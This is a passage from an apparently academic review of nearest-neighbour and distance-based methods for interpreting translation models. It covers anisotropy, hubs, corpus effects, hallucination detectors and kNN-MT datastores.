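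*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models map different input texts to different hidden states, both before and after training, and presents a method that reconstructs the exact input from those states. The proof does not cover recurrent encoders, but it shows that a hidden state can contain complete information about a word even when coverage is low, because coverage measures which similarities are strong enough to determine the ten nearest neighbours.

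A different problem with the high WordNet figures is that they may count repeats of the query word as related words. Each neighbour is a single occurrence of a word, so a list of ten can contain the same word several times, including the query word. In the Seq2Seq-Vis case, most neighbours of the *dunkel* state were other uses of *dunkel*. Ghader and Monz do not specify how they counted such repeats. WordNet groups a word with its synonyms, so a program that looks up the group could count the word as related to itself.

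The results for English adverbs suggest that repeats of the same word did matter. WordNet gives adverbs no broader or narrower terms, so there are few related words to find, yet the transformer's WordNet coverage for them was 74 per cent. Some of the transformer's lead may therefore come from placing different uses of one word close together, which is a more modest achievement than grouping words by meaning.

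The German result for the recurrent model is also puzzling. Coverage was 51 per cent overall, 48 per cent for verbs, 28 for nouns, 60 for adjectives and 23 for adverbs. If these four classes make up the total, at most 28 per cent of the words can be nouns, which seems too few for German. The English figures don't have this problem and are safer to rely on.

None of the percentages comes with a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected overlap between neighbour lists from two unrelated sets of vectors is *k*/(*n* − 1), the same as for a random plot layout. With *k* = 10 neighbours and *n* = 30,000 words, that is about 0.03 per cent, so even 18 per cent is far above chance. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, which makes it easier to compare models with 1,024 and 512 numbers per state.

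An untrained encoder would be a more demanding baseline. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the state it received, so much of the embedding can reach the top even if the weights are random. Ghader and Monz left such shortcuts out of their recurrent model because earlier work had found that they hurt performance. They suggest that a simpler path from embedding to hidden state may explain the transformer's higher embedding coverage. Running both encoders with random weights would show how much of the gap between 18 and 37 per cent comes from the design and how much from training.

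The syntax scores need a baseline too. Nouns tend to occur in noun phrases whatever the model has learned, so two randomly chosen nouns will often have similar trees. If random pairs of the same part of speech scored 0.30, the transformer's 0.31 would be barely above the baseline and the recurrent model's 0.38 only modestly above it.

### When all states point in a similar direction

Even with a good baseline, cosine similarity can make two hidden states look almost identical only because they share a large coordinate. For example, the states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. If we drop the first coordinate, the remaining vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0.

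A set of vectors is anisotropic if they point in some directions more than others. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this by the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. In the language model GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and ELMo, a recurrent model, were also anisotropic in every layer above the input.

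Such averages are far too high to be accidental. If vectors of 512 numbers pointed in random directions, about 95 per cent of pairs would have a similarity below 0.07. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares vectors from real models with random ones and attributes the difference to the attention mechanism itself.

Anisotropy also occurs in models without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.9999 for the raw states of one such model, the small language model Mamba-130M. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the word embeddings of six large current models and finds those of GPT-OSS-120B about sixty times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

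A similarity of 0.95 therefore indicates a close match if random pairs of words average 0.1, but if they average 0.99, the two states are less alike than an average random pair. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the random average for the same layer.

Subtracting the same number from every similarity makes the values easier to interpret but leaves the neighbours in the same order. To change the order, an analyst can centre the states by subtracting their average vector before computing similarities. *Kronecker Embeddings* does this throughout.

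Centring can make the data look better spread than they are. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that centring brings the average cosine similarity between random pairs close to 0 whatever the shape of the data. If all the states lay along a single line, centring would put some on each side of the origin. Pairs on the same side would have a similarity of 1 and pairs on opposite sides −1, and these would largely cancel out in the average.

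Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy harms the model itself. Stollenwerk (2025) argues in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that it limits how much meaning embeddings can express, and that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, is an important cause. A modified version of Adam produced better embeddings and, with enough training data, better models. Gao and colleagues (2019) had already improved translation transformers by penalising high similarity between embeddings.

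Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, are more sceptical. They trained 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying settings such as the number of examples per training step. They then measured how evenly each model used the dimensions of the matrix that converts hidden states into scores for each token. The best models often used them evenly, but some models with very uneven matrices did well and some with even ones did badly. Average cosine similarity predicted performance no more reliably. They concluded that such measures mainly reflect the training settings.

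Other work suggests that anisotropy may have benefits. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that syntax may favour states with few dimensions, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the best degree of anisotropy seems to depend on the task.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A new training algorithm can improve a model and reduce anisotropy without the reduced anisotropy causing the improvement. Kulkarni and colleagues also studied models far smaller than those in common use. Even when a model with crowded states translates well, its neighbour lists can still be misleading for error analysis if the large shared component determines which states are closest.

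### When a few dimensions decide the neighbours

This can happen when the shared component varies from state to state. If we add (3, 1, 0) to the example above and use (10, 1, 0) as the query, the new state matches the query in the last two coordinates. But its cosine similarity is only 0.98, so (10, 0, 1) still ranks first with 0.99. Without the first coordinate, the new state has a similarity of 1 and (10, 0, 1) has 0, so the first coordinate alone reverses their order.

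Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the same problem in four transformer language models. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution across 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension out of 768 accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average similarity. Its mean value in the last layer was 180, while the other dimensions averaged close to 0.

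They then removed the dominant dimension and compared the new similarities with the old ones. The new similarities explained only 2.8 per cent of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, and 4.6 per cent in BERT's layer 11. For word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, the figure was 99.8 per cent. So in some layers of the transformers, one dimension almost entirely determined which pairs looked most alike.

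That would be reasonable if the models relied on the same dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting individual dimensions to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity made almost no difference. They seemed to reflect full stops and the first position in the text more than meaning.

The best remedy they found was to standardise the states. For each dimension, the analyst subtracts its mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

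z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Standardising gives every dimension the same spread. With standardised dimensions, the similarities agreed better with human ratings of word pairs in almost every layer. Centring alone helped less in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant dimensions there also varied a great deal. But standardising also gives a dimension that contains only noise as much weight as any other.

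Large values are still common in newer models, though not in all of them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. One or two directions can hold most of the variance in layers with very large values, compared with hundreds in models without them. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds extreme values in a few fixed dimensions, mainly on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These values persist through the middle layers and shrink towards the end.

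Such dimensions do sometimes matter. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies last-layer dimensions that have extreme values for most inputs, in many modern models, and finds that they help the model predict frequent words. An analyst who wants to see what a word means in context has good reason to reduce their influence, but doing so might remove the cause of an error in which the system produced a common word like *to* instead of *dark*.

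Ghader and Monz used cosine similarity without any of these corrections. Nobody has reported whether a few dimensions dominated their encoders, and we can't infer this from the figures for language models, because translation encoders are trained on a different task. Repeating the count with standardised states would take little work, and the transformer's lead would be much more convincing if it survived.

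### Hubs: states that appear in too many lists

Some stored states, called hubs, appear in far more nearest-neighbour lists than average. For a state *x*, let Nₖ(*x*) be the number of lists of *k* neighbours that contain it. If every state serves as a query once, the average of Nₖ is exactly *k*, because each list contains *k* states. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) set *k* at 10 and count a state as a hub if it appears in at least 100 lists.

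The usual explanation is that when distances in many dimensions are nearly equal, a point slightly nearer the centre can be a neighbour of many others without being close to any of them. The same explanation applies to the single extra point that kept t-SNE from showing two clusters.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections. The table gives their counts for the last hidden state of each passage in Pile10k, a mixed collection. They scaled all states to the same length before computing the cosine rankings.

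| Model | Hubs by Euclidean distance | Most lists for one hub | Hubs by cosine similarity | Most lists for one hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| Mistral | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| Opt | 181 | 700 | 180 | 707 |
| Llama | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |
| Olmo | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |

In Pythia, the 404 hubs were less than 1 per cent of the passages but filled about 15 per cent of all places in the Euclidean lists. With cosine similarity, they filled about 4 per cent. The hubs were mostly unrelated in meaning to the passages whose lists they appeared in.

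The number of dimensions cannot be the only cause of these hubs, because Pythia had none early in training and developed them later, while its states kept the same number of dimensions. A hub count from one model or checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to the count in another.

Hubs are harmless in some comparisons. When a language model predicts the next token, it compares the current state with a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and common tokens such as *the* and the comma repeatedly rank near the top. Nielsen and colleagues show that these hubs reflect word frequency in the kind of text at hand. When Pythia's top prediction for Pile10k was a hub, it was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for other tokens. Hubs are a nuisance when researchers compare hidden states with each other, as they do in a neighbour lookup.

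The easiest check is to count how often each stored state appears in the neighbour lists of other queries. In the *dunkel* case, the decoder states at *gets* and *streets* shared neighbours, which a hub could have caused. This is unlikely because the neighbouring sentences continued with forms of *dark*, but a count would have shown whether a hub was responsible.

Several methods reduce the influence of hubs by penalising states that are close to everything. Cross-domain similarity local scaling, one of the methods Nielsen and colleagues list, doubles the similarity between two vectors and subtracts each vector's average similarity to its nearest neighbours. Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and an average of 0.78, while another state has a similarity of 0.75 and an average of 0.60. The query's own average is the same for both, so we can leave it out. The hub then scores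 1.60 − 0.78 = 0.82 and the other state scores 1.50 − 0.60 = 0.90, so the other state now ranks above the hub.

### The effect of the corpus searched

A list of examples can also mislead because of the text it comes from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of individual units (single dimensions) in BERT's last layer. They represented each sentence by one hidden state and listed the ten sentences with the highest value for a given unit.

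For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, while those from a collection of novels described people taking out objects such as documents and business cards. Each list suggested a clear meaning, so a researcher who had searched only one corpus would have confidently misinterpreted the unit.

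To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for a pattern in each list without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found one in 80 per cent of the lists for single units, 82 per cent of the lists for random directions in the space, and only 14 per cent of the random selections. Finding a pattern in a unit's list is therefore no evidence that the unit has a special role. On average, the annotators saw 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four text collections.

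The researchers give three reasons. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the extreme sentences in a given direction come from different places. Second, nearby sentences tend to be similar in content, so almost any short list has a theme. Third, people are quick to see patterns, some much more so than others. Along a few directions, however, certain words did become steadily more or less frequent in all four collections.

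Neighbour lists are less prone to this illusion because a neighbour has to resemble the query across all dimensions, not just one. But if a datastore contains only parliamentary debates, every neighbour of *dunkel* will come from a debate, and the analyst may mistake a habit of politicians for a property of the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend searching several corpora separately. A single mixed collection also offers some protection against patterns that exist in only one kind of text, provided the examples come from different parts of it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses this check on units that promote a particular next word, and finds that each set of top examples spans at least two sub-collections. Two is a low minimum, but it is enough to rule out such patterns.

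More recent work has raised the problem of random baselines again. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and had software describe the resulting features. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. Tests with known answers are better at telling trained models from random ones. On most such measures in *SAEBench* (2025), features from a trained version of Pythia-1B scored clearly higher than those from a random version.

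Coverage by WordNet is closer to a test with known answers, because its links between words don't depend on what an annotator can imagine. But Ghader and Monz took their held-out sentences from the same collection as the training data. Their percentages might be quite different for medical leaflets or film subtitles, where an engineer is more likely to be looking for errors.

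## Distances between representations as predictors of translation errors

Corpus-wide counts describe how a model arranges its states, but they don't measure whether its translations are right. In an early test of whether distance predicts errors, Johnson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between dissimilarity and BLEU. Many later tests concern hallucinated translations, which are too rare to affect average scores much but can destroy a user's trust.

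A hallucinated translation is usually fluent, but its content is detached from the source. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) give the example of a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and marvelling at the view, which the system translated as *The staff were very friendly and helpful*. They call this a fully detached hallucination. A strongly detached one keeps some link to the source, and an oscillatory one repeats words or phrases.

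A detector gives each translation a score, which is higher for more suspect translations. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random hallucination scores higher than a random other translation. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The user also needs a threshold above which to flag translations. Recall is the share of hallucinations that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other translations that do. Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at 90 per cent recall.

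Suppose two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other translations score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold low enough to catch both hallucinations also flags the translation at 0.5, which makes the false-alarm rate one third.

### Unusual attention patterns

Guerreiro and colleagues expect a system that ignores the source to distribute its attention abnormally. They average the attention weights in the last decoder layer over all the steps of a translation, which gives each source token a share of the total. Researchers can compare these shares by distance in much the same way as hidden states.

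Their first score measures how far attention is from perfectly even. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each source token's share of attention and an even share. With four source tokens, an even share is 0.25, so for shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 the differences add up to 0.9 and the score is 0.45.

The second score uses a datastore of attention patterns from 250,000 translations that an automatic measure had rated highly. The software takes up to 1,000 patterns from translations of similar length, finds the four nearest and averages their distances. This is a nearest-neighbour lookup with *k* = 4, but it uses a distance from optimal transport, which is the least movement needed to turn one pattern into another. Movement is the amount of attention moved multiplied by the number of positions it moves. To turn (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), 0.6 has to move two positions,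 so the distance is 1.2.

A combined detector uses the first score when it is extreme and the second otherwise. Guerreiro and colleagues tested all three on 3,415 German-to-English translations, of which annotators had labelled 294 as hallucinations:

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the output | 0.83 | 59% |
| Distance from even attention | 0.80 | 72% |
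| Distance from attention in good translations | 0.84 | 48% |
| Combined attention detector | 0.87 | 48% |
| CometKiwi, a model trained on human quality ratings | 0.87 | 54% |
| LaBSE, a model that compares sentence meanings | 0.92 | 27% |

The log-probability is the important baseline, because the translation system computes it anyway and it involves no distances. The combined detector beat it, but not by much. The detector did best on fully detached hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.97 and 4 per cent false alarms, and worst on strongly detached ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 and 65 per cent false alarms. It also missed outright copies of the German sentence, because the system attends to the words in order when copying, as it does in many good translations.

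The advantage disappeared in a larger test. For *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues collected annotated translations by NLLB-200, a multilingual model, in 18 translation directions. The combined attention detector scored 0.53 on average, close to chance, while log-probability scored 0.79. A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the low score, since the same code came within about two points of the original result on the German–English data. In most of NLLB's attention components, about 75 per cent of the attention went to the end-of-sentence token, but removing that token hardly helped.

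The attention detector was more useful for omissions, the type of error in the *dunkel* sentence. It scored 0.71, compared with 0.56 for log-probability. The best score, 0.77, came from a method that estimates how much each source token contributed to the output.

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, re-examined the German–English data using all six decoder layers. For fully detached hallucinations, their version of the distance from even attention scored 0.95 in the third layer and 0.75 in the last. For repetitions, the last layer scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Guerreiro and colleagues had reached 0.96 for fully detached hallucinations with the last layer alone, using a formula that ignored word positions and averaged the attention before measuring its distance. The choice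 of formula may therefore matter as much as the layer.

The best detector of fully detached hallucinations in the 2026 study, with a score of 0.957, measured how often the decoder switched its main attention from one source token to another. In these hallucinations, the decoder hardly switched. This symptom doesn't show whether the encoder states contained little that the decoder could use or the decoder continued from its own earlier words.

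Onyshchuk and colleagues also tried the approach on news summaries, where it barely worked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was about 57 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. They also chose the threshold on the test data, which inflates the result. They point out that a model can attend to the right words and still misreport them.

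### Distance from the training data

A different approach is to ask whether a sentence's hidden states resemble those of the training data at all. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the final encoder states of each sentence into one vector, and do the same for the decoder states. From 100,000 English–French training pairs they calculate the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. The Mahalanobis score of a new vector *x* is

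D(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the dimensions vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, each divided by that dimension's variance. Suppose the variances are 4 and 1. A vector that differs from the mean by (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1, while one that differs by (0, 2) scores 4/1 = 4. Both are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the second is more unusual. The scaling also keeps a few high-variance dimensions from dominating the result, a common problem with anisotropic states.

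Ren and colleagues improved the score by subtracting the sentence's distance to general web text. The relative score is therefore high only if the sentence is further from the training data than from web text.

The relative encoder score was very good at distinguishing three unfamiliar kinds of text from the usual test sentences, with AUROCs of 0.96 for the Koran and computing texts and 0.97 for film subtitles. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a system's output is under its own model, had AUROCs of 0.66 for the Koran, 0.34 for computing texts and 0.36 for subtitles. The encoder score failed on legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.39, possibly because they share much of their vocabulary with the training data.

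Results for summarisation were similar. A model trained on BBC articles sometimes summarised CNN articles as *All images are copyrighted*. The relative decoder score separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.42 for perplexity.

But a system can translate an unfamiliar sentence well and a familiar one badly. Ren and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with the quality of the output, as rated by an automatic measure for translations and by people for summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that a score puts the outputs in exactly the right order and 0 means that it is uninformative:

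| Task and score | Familiar text only | All text |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: perplexity | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Translation: encoder distance | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Translation: both combined | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Summaries: perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Summaries: decoder distance | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Summaries: both combined | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Among BBC articles, distance was almost useless for telling good summaries from bad ones. It became useful only when the researchers mixed in other kinds of text, so it seems mainly to have reflected which kinds the model handles badly. For translation, distance was a weaker predictor than perplexity in both columns, but combining the two helped somewhat. An engineer could reasonably use distance to decide which documents need a human translator, but it would be much less help in finding the one bad sentence in a document of a familiar type.

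### Similarity measured by another model

LaBSE, the strongest detector in the German–English test, is a separate network that does not use the translation system's internal states. It turns a sentence in any of its many languages into a single vector, and its developers trained it to pick the correct translation of a sentence from a set of alternatives. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating a low cosine similarity between LaBSE's vectors for the source and the translation as a warning sign.

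Its training task is close to hallucination detection, and this seems to matter more than having a shared space for many languages. LASER, another multilingual sentence encoder, was not trained to rank translations and scored only 0.79 on the same data.

LaBSE would give *The staff were very friendly and helpful* the same score if a person had typed it. Its success is evidence that a distance between representations can predict errors, but not that the translation model's own representations contain a sign of the error, let alone that they show where it began.

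An external model also has to cover the languages being translated. When *HalOmi* tested for hallucinations and omissions together, LaBSE averaged 0.83 for widely used languages but 0.67 for less common ones such as Yoruba and Kashmiri. BLASER 2.0-QE, a newer system that predicts translation quality from multilingual sentence vectors, scored 0.85 and 0.79 on the same two groups. It performed best overall, which the researchers attribute to its broader language coverage and additional training.

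Methods that estimate how much each source token contributes to the translation use only the translation model and come closer to diagnosing errors. On the German–English data, one of them detected fully detached hallucinations as well as LaBSE did, with an AUROC of 0.99. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, altered source sentences to provoke hallucinations, looked for typical contribution patterns and used them to detect natural hallucinations.

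But provoked errors can be a poor model of natural ones. In one experiment, Dale and colleagues artificially weakened the link between NLLB's encoder and decoder. The contribution method then detected hallucinations better than log-probability did (0.83 versus 0.72). It detected natural hallucinations less well than log-probability (0.74 versus 0.79), so these may often have a cause other than a weakened link to the source.

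### When hallucinations are rare

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system translates 10,000 sentences and hallucinates in 1 per cent of them. A detector with 90 per cent recall catches 90 of the 100 hallucinations. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, it also flags 495 of the other 9,900 translations. Only 90 of the 585 flagged translations, or about 15 per cent, are hallucinations.

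None of the detectors in the German–English table has a false-alarm rate as low as 5 per cent. LaBSE's was 27 per cent, and at that rate only about 3 per cent of the translations it flags in ordinary use would be hallucinations. In the test the share was 26 per cent, because nearly one translation in ten was a hallucination. The dataset's creators had selected the 3,415 test translations from 1.8 million because they looked suspicious. Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary use, which lowers the share, but good translations are probably also easier to recognise there, which would raise it.

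A figure of 3 per cent is unworkable if a human translator has to check every flag, but a false alarm only uses extra computing time if the system simply translates again. Dale and colleagues generated ten new versions of each translation in a sample rich in errors and used LaBSE to choose among them. The share of hallucinations fell from 55 to 16 per cent.

### Translation by language models

Large language models fail in other ways, some of which can be detected without measuring distances between vectors. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts output in the wrong language and refusals to translate as hallucinations, and checks for several such failures by prompting a language model. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that many hallucinations are repetitive. A simple program can catch these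 by checking whether the most frequent four-word sequence in the translation occurs much more often than the most frequent one in the source.

Mahalanobis scores have done poorly on language models. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 warning scores on three small models and four tasks, none of them translation. The plain and relative Mahalanobis scores were each among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations. The researchers suggest that a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so its states need not look unusual. That would also explain why distance did so badly on the BBC summaries.

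In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) measured each token's distance from tokens in good answers, separately in many layers. They trained a regression to predict quality from these distances and the probability of the answer. This improved on earlier methods across eleven datasets, though again none involved translation. Since the regression learned from examples with known quality, its success does not show that an unusual state is by itself a sign of error.

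*Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) uses no reference data. It samples several answers to the same prompt and measures their disagreement by the transport distances between their hidden states. This method could still miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

Small additions may be the hardest translation errors to detect from distances between representations. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe a language model that translated "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch as North Korea's programme, although the English source never names the country. In their first experiments, LaBSE was inadequate for detecting slight additions on the same topic, which is unsurprising because a few plausible words barely change the meaning of a whole sentence.

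They turned instead to a quality model with extra training on artificial additions, and to software that matches words in the translation to words in the source. The software flags a translation if two or three consecutive words have no counterpart in the source. It misses single added words, but lowering the limit to one would produce too many false alarms, because good translations also contain occasional unmatched words.

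## Experiments that change the data, the prediction or the hidden state

A distance may predict translation errors without helping to cause them. In the *dunkel* case, Strobelt and colleagues tested for a cause by forcing a different word into the output, without changing the neighbours. Other experiments change the neighbours, the training examples they come from, or the hidden states that a lookup compares.

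### Letting the neighbours vote

In *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020) made neighbour lookup part of the translation system. Their method, kNN-MT, adds a datastore to a trained model without further training. For each step of many translated sentences, the datastore holds the decoder state and the next word of the human translation. At each step of a new translation, the system looks up the 64 nearest saved states, and each one adds weight to the word saved with it.

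Closer neighbours have more weight. If neighbour *j* lies at squared Euclidean distance dⱼ, the neighbours together give a word *y* the probability

p_kNN(y) = Σ exp(−dⱼ / T) for neighbours saved with *y* ÷ Σ exp(−dⱼ / T) for all neighbours

The temperature *T* controls how fast a neighbour's weight falls with distance. The system then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction, using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

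p(y) = λ × p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) × p_model(y)

Suppose the search at the step after *gets* returned only three neighbours, saved with *dark*, *to* and *dark*, at squared distances of 20, 30 and 50. With a temperature of 10, their weights are exp(−2) = 0.135, exp(−3) = 0.050 and exp(−5) = 0.007, so *dark* gets a probability of 0.142/0.192, or 0.74. If the model alone gave *dark* a probability of 0.45 and λ is 0.4, the mixed probability is 0.4 × 0.74 + 0.6 × 0.45, or about 0.57. With a temperature of 1, the nearest neighbour would get almost all the weight. With a temperature of 100, *dark* would get 0.66 from the neighbours, close to the two thirds it would get if all three had equal weight.

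On German-to-English news, kNN-MT raised a strong system's score from 37.59 to 39.08 BLEU, although the datastore contained only text from the system's own training data. The gains were much larger for specialised text. Across medical, legal, computing, Koran and subtitle texts, the average rose from 33.82 to 42.63 with a separate datastore for each domain, and to 43.04 with one datastore for everything. A datastore of news alone raised the average to only 34.89, so most of the improvement came from new text. Searching billions of states made translation about a hundred times slower.

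These results are good evidence that the words that followed similar decoder states help predict the right next word, since mixing them in improved the translation of thousands of sentences. The *dunkel* lookup could only illustrate this claim.

Khandelwal and colleagues also looked at the neighbours behind individual words, this time predicting from the neighbours alone. When the system wrote *military*, every neighbour had been saved with that word. The sentence being translated was about political control of the armed forces, and so were the sentences behind the nearest neighbours, though these described different countries and centuries. The system also produced the name *Haysom*, which did not occur in the datastore, from the pieces *Hay* and *som*. Neighbours for the first piece included *Hayes* and *Haydn*, and those for the second included *Grissom* and *Folsom*. A neighbour can therefore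 supply the right word piece even if its sentence is about an unrelated topic.

The paper calls the method easily interpretable, which is fair for the mixed system. The neighbours are terms in the formula, so anyone can calculate the effect of removing one. If the neighbour at distance 20 were removed and not replaced, the vote for *dark* in the example would fall from 0.74 to 0.12 and its mixed probability from 0.57 to 0.32.

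The model's own 0.45 would stay the same, because the base model doesn't use the datastore. The vote therefore can't explain why an ordinary system produced *to*.

### Why the vote helps

kNN-MT grew out of a method for language models that Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*. It reduced perplexity (lower is better) by 2.9 points to 15.79, again with a datastore built from the model's own training text. They concluded that learning which texts are similar is easier than predicting the next word, and that neighbours help most with rare patterns such as facts.

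Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found a more mundane explanation for much of the gain. The datastore holds vectors taken just after attention in the top layer, slightly earlier than the vectors from which the model normally predicts. They discarded the datastore, trained one extra vector per vocabulary item to predict words from this earlier stage, and mixed these predictions with the model's usual ones. Perplexity fell from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with 19.10 for a datastore of about 150 million states. They estimated that combining two representations of the same context could provide about 55 per cent of the benefit without retrieving any examples.

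The rest of the benefit did seem to need the datastore, since perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew. But perplexity was worse with an exact search for the nearest neighbours (19.74) than with a fast approximate search that misses some of them (19.17). Adjusting the temperature reduced the difference without removing it. Xu, Alon and Neubig suspect that the exact search fits the training text too closely. The result counts against treating an exact neighbour list as the best account of a prediction, although the experiments covered language modelling and not translation.

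Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Is Needed?*, asked which stored states matter for translation. They called a state "known" if the base model alone predicted the word saved with it, and "unknown" if not. In four specialised domains, 56 to 73 per cent of the states were known. They defined a state's knowledge margin as the number of known neighbours, counting outward from the nearest, before the first unknown one. If the nearest five are, in order, known, known, known, unknown and known, the margin is 3.

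The margin predicted errors very well. On sentences outside the datastore, the base model predicted more than 95 per cent of words correctly where the margin was at least 32, and fewer than half where it was below 4. In a typical failure, the model ended the drug name *Cyanokit* with *ite* instead of *it*. All eight neighbours shown for that step came from other mentions of the drug, were unknown, and had been saved with the correct ending.

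This works better than most of the warning scores based on distance alone, probably because the margin depends on whether the model succeeded in similar contexts and uses distance only to find them. Computing the margin therefore requires human translations from the right domain, which an engineer may not have.

Zhu and colleagues also deleted parts of the medical datastore to see which states the mixed system needed. They used a variant of kNN-MT in which a small extra network decides how far to rely on the neighbours:

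| States deleted | Share of the datastore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.98 |
| Known states with a high margin | 45% | 57.66 |
| Random states | 45% | 54.08 |
| All known states | 73% | 42.73 |
| Base model without a datastore | – | 39.73 |

Deleting states from regions where the model was reliable did almost no harm. Deleting every known state removed most of the gain, although the model could predict each of those words by itself. This may be partly because that deletion was larger than the others. Another plausible reason is that, in regions where the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, only the states whose words it gets wrong would remain for the lookup to retrieve.

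Researchers can also use datastores to test whether languages share representations, without drawing a plot. Khandelwal and colleagues gave a multilingual model a datastore of translations from English, then had it translate from other languages, such as German into Japanese. The average score over eight language pairs rose from 16.98 to 17.96 BLEU. In his thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, David Stap found that languages with little data benefit more from a datastore in a well-resourced language than from a small one of their own. Datastores that combined several languages did better still, and restricting them to related languages made translation up to 5.3 times faster at similar quality.

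So the decoder states for different source languages are close enough for lookup across languages to help. But a decoder state also reflects the words the system has already written, which are in the same target language whatever the source. Some of the gain might come from that shared context rather than from a shared representation of the source sentence.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied a similar vote to text classification. They replaced the last step of trained classifiers with a vote among the 75 nearest training examples at each layer, and accuracy hardly changed (on film reviews, for instance, it was 86.6 instead of 86.7 per cent). To find the important words in a review, they removed one word at a time and measured how much agreement among the neighbours dropped. This picked out an average of 3.7 words per review,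 compared with 5.8 when they measured the drop in the network's confidence.

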